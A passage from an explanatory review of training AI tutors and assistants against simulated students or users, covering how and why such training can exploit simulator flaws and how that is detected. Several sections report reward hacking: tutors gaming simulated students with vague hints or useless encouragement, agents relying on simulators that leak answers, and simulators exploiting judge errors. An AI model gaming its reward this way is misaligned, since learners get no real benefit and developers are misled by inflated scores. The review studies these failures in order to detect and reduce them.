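| Fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5% ± 1.3 |

In editing, training with the prompted simulator made the agent clearly worse than no training at all. It also raised the agent's average output from about 2,500 to 4,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues explain that the prompted simulator accepts bad edits and reveals the reference text, which it can see, too early. An agent that learned to rely on this would do badly with a user who reveals less. The scores fit that explanation but don't show which flaw, if any, the agent exploited.

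The word "human" could mislead here, because no people took part. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in both the fine-tuning conversations and the final tests. It also decided whether the maths answers were correct. The fine-tuned simulator therefore imitated the test user. Its advantage shows that an agent does better when its training partner resembles its test partner, but not whether either partner resembles a person.

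The maths results are partial evidence against the worry. Training with the unimproved simulator raised accuracy by 7 points, and the further 2.2 points from fine-tuning it are within the variation between runs. The benchmark presents the user as a confused student and the agent as a tutor, but it scores the agent's final answer and never tests the student, so an agent can do well by solving the problem itself, whatever the user is like. Editing depends more on finding out what the user wants. This could explain why a poor simulator did harm in editing but not in maths, though the editing run also had twice as many updates. If so, tutoring should be more like editing, because a tutor's reward depends entirely on what the student model does.

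### Tutors trained on formulas

In tutoring, the experiments that most resemble this failure use sets of equations as simulated students. The most detailed study is by Olukola and Rahimi, whose tutors over-used encouragement. Its tutor is a small neural network that teaches a Python course with 27 concepts. Each action raises the learner's mastery by a fixed base amount, which the program adjusts for struggling, average or advanced learners. For each reward, the researchers ran 30 sessions of 150 interactions.

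| Reward | Share of encouragement | Average mastery gain, by type of learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement only | 25.8% | 0.011–0.013 |
| Engagement, mastery and appropriateness | 32.6% | 0.010–0.016 |
| Mastery only | 1.9% | 0.014–0.021 |

A tutor choosing at random among its eight actions would encourage the learner 12.5% of the time. Reward scaling probably explains why the mixed version produced the most encouragement, even though it weights mastery at 0.5 and engagement at 0.3. The program multiplies engagement by 3 and mastery by 100 before weighting them. Encouragement raises engagement by up to 0.8, which adds at most 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the reward. A typical mastery gain of 0.01 adds only 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.50.

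Olukola and Rahimi's experiment is only an analogy for exploiting a simulated student, because in that failure the simulated student gains where a person would not. They designed encouragement to be useless, which they call a worst case because timely encouragement may help a real learner persist. Their simulated learners correctly gained nothing from it, and the tutor chose it because the reward function also rewarded engagement. The experiment does show that optimization will find a highly rewarded but useless action among eight options, and that adding some reward for learning may not stop it.

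*RL-Powered Hint Generation for Adaptive Math Tutoring* (Ravindren, 2026), a Stanford student project, comes closer because its tutor writes hints in words. The tutor is a language model with half a billion parameters, and the simulated student is a knowledge-tracing formula. After one round of preference optimization, a judge model accepted only 4.4% of the tutor's hints, but the formula still calculated a mastery gain of 0.487. Ravindren concludes that vague hints exploited a flaw in the simulated student.

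However, a tutor that had only imitated expert hints had 62.2% of its hints accepted and produced a larger gain, 0.574. The simulated student therefore ranked those two tutors correctly, but the bad hints still produced 85% as much gain as the good ones, which leaves little incentive to improve them. In another set of runs, almost any coherent hint led to success about 60% of the time, and the tutor drifted towards short, generic text. The project is minor evidence at best, because its text wrongly describes 0.487 as higher than 0.574 and the judge was a small model.

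### When training on a flawed student still helps

Training with a single simulated student, even a flawed one, doesn't always make a tutor worse by other measures. The EDUARDO tutors improved on outside benchmarks after training with one frozen Llama model. Competitive players found fewer errors in a chess tutor's advice after the tutor trained with a student model based on real games.

Real and false gains can occur together, as in the example where 8.0 of 12.5 points were real. Early in training, the tutor often has a lot of bad tutoring to correct, and the corrections may help both simulated students and people. False gains tend to matter more once the easy improvements run out. The reward-model curves show this pattern, and the customer-service agent that peaked after 600 to 700 updates may show it too.

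Tutoring runs may have been too short to show this decline. The main runs by Zeng and colleagues used 64 tasks per update, with eight attempts at each. If the temperature experiment used the same settings, the decline began after more than 300,000 conversations, about 19 times as many as in a whole TutorRL run. The two projects differ too much for this to predict when a tutor would start to decline, but it does mean that a good result from a short run is weak evidence about a run with ten or twenty times as much training.

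The benchmark gains are also weaker evidence about the simulated student than they seem. Removing the gates from the 4B EDUARDO tutor's training hardly changed its simulated gain but lowered its win rate against human teachers, so at least some of the improvement came from the judge's rules rather than the student's test scores. Many of the benchmarks use language models as judges or students, and these may share the training student's artifacts. People rated the chess advice, which avoids this problem, but their ratings don't measure whether anyone played better after reading it.

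## How exploitation is detected and reduced

To find out what caused a simulated learning gain, a developer can change one thing at a time, such as the tutor's wording, the student model or the test, and check whether the gain remains. Most of these checks only need more runs of the simulator, but finding out what people learn requires testing the tutor with human students.

### Subtracting what happens without teaching

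Part of a simulated student's gain may occur without any teaching, and comparison arms can measure that part. In a practice-only arm, the student model attempts the problem without a tutor and then takes the post-test. In a control-tutor arm, it receives messages that contain no relevant instruction. Another model can produce these by removing the mathematics from the real tutor's messages and leaving the encouragement, the reminders to be careful and the requests to try again.

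The simulated gains in this example are invented.

| Arm | Untrained tutor (points) | Trained tutor (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tutor's full messages | 19 | 24 |
| The same messages without the mathematics | 12 | 20 |
| The student practising alone | 10 | 10 |

Practice alone accounts for 10 of the trained tutor's 24 points, and the stripped messages add another 10. Only 4 points depend on the mathematics, compared with 7 for the untrained tutor. Training raised the simulated gain by 5 points but reduced the part that depends on instruction by 3. This would suggest that the tutor learned to prompt the student model rather than teach it, although the stripped messages might also help people.

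The control has to match the tutor, because a developer who subtracted only the practice arm would get 9 points for the untrained tutor and 14 for the trained one, and training would still look like a 5-point improvement. Subtracting a fixed amount from every reward would not change GRPO's advantages, so it would not affect what the tutor learns. A separate control for every dialogue would, but it would require running each conversation twice. None of the tutoring rewards described so far includes such a control.

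Subtraction can also understate the effect of teaching. Suppose the mathematics alone would raise the score by 18 points, the encouragement alone by 18, and both together by 24. Whichever part the developer removes then appears to be worth only 6. Small differences are also hard to measure. Macina and colleagues report intervals of about ±0.04 for their simulated gains. The difference between two independent arms with intervals that wide would have an interval of almost ±0.06, too wide to tell a gain of 0.04 from none. Using the same problems in both arms should narrow it.

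Trials with people use similar arms. *StudentBench* (2026) compares an hour of AI tutoring, an hour of human tutoring and no tutoring on questions from the GRE, an American admission test for graduate school. Students in all three arms spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes on the pre-test, so comparing a tutored arm with the untutored one removes the benefit of that review. The post-test has different questions. To prevent reward hacking, the researchers never showed it to the AI tutors and told them not to speculate about it. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains.

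### Changing the wording, the student and the test

Other checks look for particular artifacts. Each one misses some kinds of exploitation.

| Check | What it suggests if the gain disappears | What can survive it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase the tutor's messages | The student model responded to particular wording | A stated answer, or advice to check one's work |
| Remove a single message | That message produced the gain | Anything the tutor said twice |
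| Use a student from another model family | The artifact belongs to one family | Habits that most language models share |
| Test on a new problem of a different form | The student reused text from the dialogue | General prompts to reason carefully |
| Run a trial with people | People don't benefit, if the trial is large enough | Flaws in the test itself |

The developer has to paraphrase the tutor's messages during the conversation, before the student replies. Rewording the finished transcript would not affect a masked post-test, which hides the tutor's messages. The developer should also paraphrase the untrained tutor's messages, because the paraphrasing model may make messages clearer or correct their mistakes. If paraphrasing shrinks only the trained tutor's gain, that tutor's exact wording probably mattered.

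To find the message responsible for a gain, a developer can calculate

*c*ᵢ = P(correct answer | whole dialogue) − P(correct answer | dialogue without message *i*)

for each tutor message *i*. A high value for "go over each step before you answer" would suggest a prompt effect, while a high value for an explanation of borrowing would be more encouraging. But if the tutor states the answer twice, removing either statement may change nothing, so both get a value near zero. The student's later replies also still respond to the missing message. Rerunning the conversation from that point avoids this, but the rest of the dialogue then changes too, so the developer has to average over several reruns.

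A delayed test can't measure retention in a simulated student whose weights are frozen, because the dialogue in its context doesn't fade with time. That requires human students or simulated students whose weights change, such as the models that Cetin and colleagues fine-tuned on their teacher's explanations.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, included a transfer test with human students. Students answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time after help from Google's LearnLM supervised by human tutors, and 60.7% of the time after help from a human tutor alone. The paper's interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the advantage is likely but not certain. A trial would need about 1,200 students in each arm, each answering one question, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5.5-point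 difference at the usual 5% level. That is a lot of students for a check that a developer might want to repeat after every training run.

### Testing a tutor on several simulated students

Researchers were comparing teaching policies across several student models before language-model tutors existed. Most experiments with real students are expensive, and new ways of teaching often don't help, so Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, wanted to estimate in advance which policies were worth testing. Their method calculates how well each policy does with each of several student models. Policy A counts as better than policy B only if it does better with all of them.

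In an invented example, tutor B produces gains of 26, 15 and 14 points with three student models, and tutor C produces gains of 24, 22 and 17. C has the higher average, at 21 points compared with about 18, but B does better with the first model, so the rule doesn't rank either tutor above the other. A single bad student model can therefore prevent the rule from favoring a tutor that really is better.

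Averages can also hide opposite effects. In the Stanford course project *RL Reward Design in Personal Finance*, Argento and Wu trained teaching policies with three learner models based on knowledge tracing. Policies rewarded according to a judge's preferences covered a wider range of concepts than policies rewarded for quiz scores with two of the models, but a narrower range with the third. Pooling the results from all three made the effect statistically undetectable. The preference-trained policies produced higher quiz scores only with the two models where they covered a wider range, but the judge preferred their sessions with all three.

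In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cross-simulator test on a language-model tutor. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a simulated student that tracks which skills it has mastered. They based the reward on a judge model's ratings rather than a post-test score. The judge rated the tutor's conduct in eight areas, such as accuracy, withholding the answer and adapting to the student. After training, they paired the tutor with simulated students from two other projects.

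| Simulated student | Untrained tutor | Trained tutor | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEARL's own | 79.6 | 92.9 | 13.3 |
| MathDial's | 82.3 | 93.3 | 11.0 |
| SocraticLM's | 78.6 | 93.5 | 14.9 |

The improvement doesn't depend on PEARL's own simulated student. But the training judge apparently scored all three rows, since the scores in the first row are identical to those it gave in another of the paper's experiments. If this judge gives too much credit for a habit of the tutor's, that habit would raise the score with every student.

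Two further results make it unlikely that that explains the whole improvement. A different judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro, gave the untrained tutor an average rating of 69.1 and the trained one 84.2. Teachers who compared dialogues without knowing which tutor was which preferred the trained tutor in 64% of cases and the untrained one in 31%. Chang, Zhang and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the tutor's conduct improved, but these results don't measure how much any student learned.

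### When people disagree with the simulators

The best test of cross-simulator evaluation used general-purpose assistants rather than tutors. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a larger model prompted to play a person, and another was the same larger model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Judge models read the conversations and supplied the reward.

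The researchers then tested the assistants with a simulated user that had not been used to train any of them and was fine-tuned on conversations from a different period. They also had 283 people work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

| Assistant trained with | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the unfamiliar user | People's preference over the untrained assistant |
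| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No simulated user | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

The two trained assistants were practically tied when tested with the role-playing user. With the unfamiliar user, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored almost 10 points higher, and people preferred it in 57.3% of direct comparisons. Suh and colleagues suggest tests with other simulators as a practical substitute for human studies, and this result supports that use for ranking assistants.

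The human study gives the simulated results less support on whether training helped at all. With the unfamiliar simulated user, the assistant trained by role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, but people had no clear preference between the two. Some of that gap may come from the judges, since the same judges that supplied the training reward apparently scored this test too. The people also did only three kinds of writing, while the simulated conversations covered many tasks. Even so, a developer without the human study would have reported a clear improvement.

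Agreement among simulators is weak evidence that one tutor is better than another if the simulators share a flaw. Suppose each of three simulators has a 20% chance of ranking the worse of two tutors higher. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together only 0.8% of the time. If their mistakes all come from the same shared flaw, they will be wrong together 20% of the time, so using three simulators is no more reliable than using one.

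Averaging across simulators doesn't remove an error they share. Suppose the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 3 points and each simulator's independent part has a standard deviation of 4 points. A single simulator's total error then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. Averaging four simulators reduces this to √(3² + 4²/4) ≈ 3.6 points, but adding more simulators can't reduce it below 3.

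Language-model students share some habits. Do and colleagues found that they readily correct themselves, and Balog and Bakken's simulated ten-year-olds got near-perfect reading scores. A panel of simulated students is therefore more useful if its members are likely to fail in different ways. It might combine a weak model that makes its own mistakes, a model fine-tuned on real pupils' replies and a model that follows an explicit list of skills, rather than three strong models with the same persona prompt.

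### How closely simulated students match real ones

A more realistic simulated student would leave a tutor fewer artifacts to exploit. Scarlatos and colleagues had models predict real students' replies and scored the realism of the predictions on several measures, each from 0 to 1. "Same move" measures whether the real and simulated replies do the same kind of thing, such as answering a question or asking for information. "Same error" measures whether both replies make the same error, and is scored only when the real student made one. "Mastery" measures how similarly the two replies change another model's estimate of what the student knows.

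| Simulated student | Same move | Both right or both wrong | Same error | Mastery | Similar meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 mini with reasoning | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| The same model after preference optimization | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
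| GPT-4.1 with a summary of the real conversation | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The prompted models score slightly higher on correctness because they mostly give right answers, as real students do, so a high score on this measure doesn't require insight into the student. GPT-4.1 reproduces only 19% of the student's errors, even when it is given a summary of the student's behaviour in the conversation it is simulating.

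A tutor can't learn to diagnose an error that its simulated student never makes. But no simulator could match a real pupil perfectly, because the same pupil might make a different mistake on another day. Scarlatos and colleagues say the highest achievable score is unknown. Their method also tests each simulator only on its replies to what the real tutor said, so a simulator could score well and still respond unrealistically to the unusual messages a trained tutor produces.

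Training the simulator can also lead to reward hacking. The preference optimization in the table used the average of the evaluation scores as its reward, and several of those scores are calculated by language models. Scarlatos and colleagues warn that a simulator trained this way can learn to exploit errors in the evaluation, and urge researchers to have experts check the results. When they trained a smaller model on correctness alone, its correctness score rose from 0.55 to 0.59, but most of its other scores fell.

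In the study's own expert check, three people with experience teaching or tutoring maths judged 190 turns, and their scores roughly matched the automatic ones. The optimized Llama model did better than GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt on every measure, but its lead on errors was tiny. The percentages correspond to 3 matching errors out of 49 for the Llama model and 2 out of 49 for GPT-4.1.

### Fidelity and responsiveness

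Yang and colleagues judge a simulated student on two abilities. Behavioural fidelity is how well the simulated student reproduces a particular learner's answers. Guidance responsiveness is how often the simulated student reaches the right answer after reading a wrong answer and a tutor's advice about it.

The StudentSim method trains a small Qwen model in two stages because a single learner provides too little data. The model first trains on the pooled records of 100 chess players, 200 English learners or 200 maths students. A separate copy then trains on each person's own records, about 1,000 for a chess player but only 73 for an English learner. One in five training examples includes a tutor's advice followed by the corrected answer.

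| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The improvement in fidelity is large in chess but small in the other two subjects. Much of the chess improvement comes from comparing StudentSim with a general-purpose model. Maia2, an existing model that predicts human chess moves, reaches 0.45, but it can't take advice as input.

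Responsiveness is a questionable target. For chess and maths, a language model wrote the advice, and the simulated student is expected to reach a chess engine's best move or the official solution. The records don't show what the real player or pupil would have done after reading that advice. A simulated student that always reaches the right answer gets a perfect score, even if the person it imitates would have misunderstood half of the advice. GPT-5.4, which scored 0.71, might therefore be more realistic than StudentSim, which scored 0.92. Yang and colleagues chose this target because a tutor can't learn which guidance is better from a student that ignores it. But the tutor can't learn this from a student that succeeds after any guidance either. Testing the simulators with irrelevant advice, as Do and colleagues did, would show whether they have this flaw.

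As with the flip rates, a more realistic measure would compare the simulator with people separately for each kind of advice. If 55% of players found the right move after a leading question and 80% after a direct explanation, a simulator with rates of 55% and 80% would be better for training than one with 91% for both. (These percentages are also invented, apart from StudentSim's overall 91% in chess.)

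### Chess tutors trained with different students

Yang and colleagues used their chess tutors to test whether a better simulated student produces a better tutor. A chess engine scored the simulated player's moves, and the people who rated the advice didn't know which tutor had written it.

| Training | Advice without misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalization (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
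| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The percentages correspond to 56 acceptable responses out of 74 for the untrained tutor, 53 for the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 and 67 for the one trained with StudentSim. The 3-response drop after training with GPT-5.4 could easily be chance, although that tutor also made markedly more severe factual errors. Such errors would be expected if GPT-5.4 found good moves by itself after reading false statements about the board, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. StudentSim's lead of 11 responses over the untrained tutor is harder to attribute to chance. However, only eight people did the rating, and some positions had three raters, so the 74 ratings aren't fully independent.

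It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from the simulated student. The StudentSim reward multiplied the improvement in the move by two scores that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked, one for describing the board correctly and one for following the intended teaching style. These scores measure nearly the same things that the players rated as accuracy and personalization, where StudentSim's lead is largest. The reward had no similar score for the quality of guidance, where the lead over the GPT-5.4 tutor is only 0.23 points on a five-point scale.

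Yang and colleagues attribute all three improvements to StudentSim, because both extra scores come from simple classifiers that read the simulator's internal activity. A developer can't build such classifiers for GPT-5.4, whose internals are not public, but could check board descriptions with an ordinary chess program and add that check to any reward. The published comparison doesn't include a tutor trained with StudentSim but without the two extra scores, so it doesn't show what the simulated player itself contributes.

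### More varied and more random students

One way to reduce exploitation is to vary the simulated student, which is cheaper than collecting data from real students. If the simulated students used in training have different habits, a trick that works on only one of them earns less reward on average. Zeng and colleagues' customer-service agent performed better with an unfamiliar customer after training with one that behaved more randomly.

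Suh and colleagues tested two ways of making a role-playing user more varied. One starts each conversation with a real person's first message, and the other adds a random personality trait, such as impatience. They measured the trained assistants on a benchmark of difficult real requests, each with a checklist of what a good reply should contain.

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items satisfied |
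| --- | --- |
| None | 51.1% |
| Role-play | 53.6% |
| Role-play with real first messages | 56.6% |
| Role-play with random personalities | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 61.5% |

Both changes helped, but neither matched fine-tuning on real messages. A larger, more capable role-playing model didn't help significantly, but a larger fine-tuned model raised the result to 64.8%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person, while a stronger fine-tuned model captures more of what people do.

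The assistants trained with the fine-tuned simulated user and with basic role-play did not differ significantly on mathematics and programming requests, where success depends mostly on solving the problem. A mathematics tutor can already solve the problem and has to find out what the student is thinking. A realistic simulated student could therefore matter as much in tutoring as a realistic user did in creative writing, where the two assistants differed by 12.9 points, but nobody has run this experiment with tutors.

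Varying the personas has limits, because a hundred personas that run on the same model may differ in mood and still correct themselves after any criticism. Adding randomness makes a simulator less predictable but not more human, and the noise it adds to the reward means that detecting a real difference between two explanations takes more dialogues. A developer can also keep one simulated student out of training and test the tutor on it periodically. If the gain with the training students keeps rising while the gain with the held-out student falls, training has probably gone too far. This test would catch a decline like the one Zeng and colleagues saw, but not exploitation of an artifact that all the students share.

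### Trials with people

No published trial appears to have tested real learners' knowledge before and after lessons from a language model trained against a simulated student. The closest is a trial in *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026). There, a small network called the router learns which of 20 written prompts to give the tutor for each school subject and topic, while the tutor model itself stays unchanged. GPT-5-mini scores each conversation on 14 features, such as whether the student shows understanding, and the router learns from a weighted total of the scores.

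In simulation, the trained router scored 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the fixed prompt that a tutoring company was already using. In a later trial with 359 Dutch high-school students and 656 conversations, the router scored 0.565 and the fixed prompt 0.569, so the advantage had disappeared. The comparison isn't exact, because the live router had only an eighth as much training in simulation and kept learning from the real conversations.

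The router also switched prompts after feedback from real conversations. In simulation it had favoured one in which the student explains the topic to the tutor. Afterwards it favoured one that gives warm, step-by-step support. The simulated students may have been more willing or able to explain a topic than real ones. If so, the router had learned from an artifact of the simulation, and the real feedback corrected it. But the score still comes from a language model, so the switch doesn't show which prompt taught more.

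Chang, Hogan and colleagues recorded how often a conversation led to a practice exercise. The rate was 19.1% when the router used its preferred prompt and 19.6% with the fixed prompt. It was 28.1% when the router picked prompts at random according to its estimated probabilities, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. They also compared the same students' high-scoring and low-scoring conversations, without comparing the router to the fixed prompt. Exercise accuracy was 0.76 for the high-scoring conversations and 0.70 for the low-scoring ones, which wasn't a significant difference either. Many students skipped the exercises, so the trial couldn't measure learning well.

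Adak and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung and others that combined a language-model tutor with reinforcement learning over five months in high schools. The reinforcement learning chose the practice problems, not the tutor's words, and adapted to signals from the students' interactions. Students who received this adaptive sequence of problems did better on a final exam, which they took without help, than students who received a fixed sequence. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can help real students, but it does not show that a tutor's messages stay useful after optimization against a language-model student.

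### Learning from records instead of a simulator

Some researchers avoid simulated students altogether. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) trains teaching policies on records of what earlier systems did and how students responded. To estimate how a new policy would have done, one of its methods gives more weight to the recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often:

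estimated result = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = π_new(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / π_old(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the student's situation, *a*ᵢ the recorded action and *r*ᵢ its outcome. If the old system offered a hint 50% of the time and the new one would offer it 80% of the time, each recorded hint gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. By such estimates, the new policies consistently did better than the recorded ones on four real datasets. Flaws in a simulated student can't distort these estimates, but they still depend on a model of how the old system chose its actions.

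*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) goes further by using no reward. Its policy learns to imitate recorded expert tutoring when choosing how to present each activity, and students can make some of the choices themselves. Because there is no reward to maximize, training does not push the policy toward exploiting artifacts. In a classroom study with 104 students, those taught with this policy had the highest learning gains on all five measures. On four of them, their gains were significantly higher than with a baseline that assigned the same kinds of activity without adapting to the student. The policy's advantage over one trained by reinforcement learning on recorded data was weaker.

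Neither method is easy to apply to a tutor that writes its own messages. The records contain many examples of a system choosing a hint over a worked example, but hardly any exact sentence appears twice. For a message that the old tutor was very unlikely to write, the weight π_new / π_old can be so large that a handful of conversations determine the whole estimate. A developer could use records to decide what kind of message to send and leave the wording to a language model. Reinforcement learning would then not train the wording, so it could not teach the tutor to exploit a student model's response to particular phrases, but it also could not teach it better explanations.
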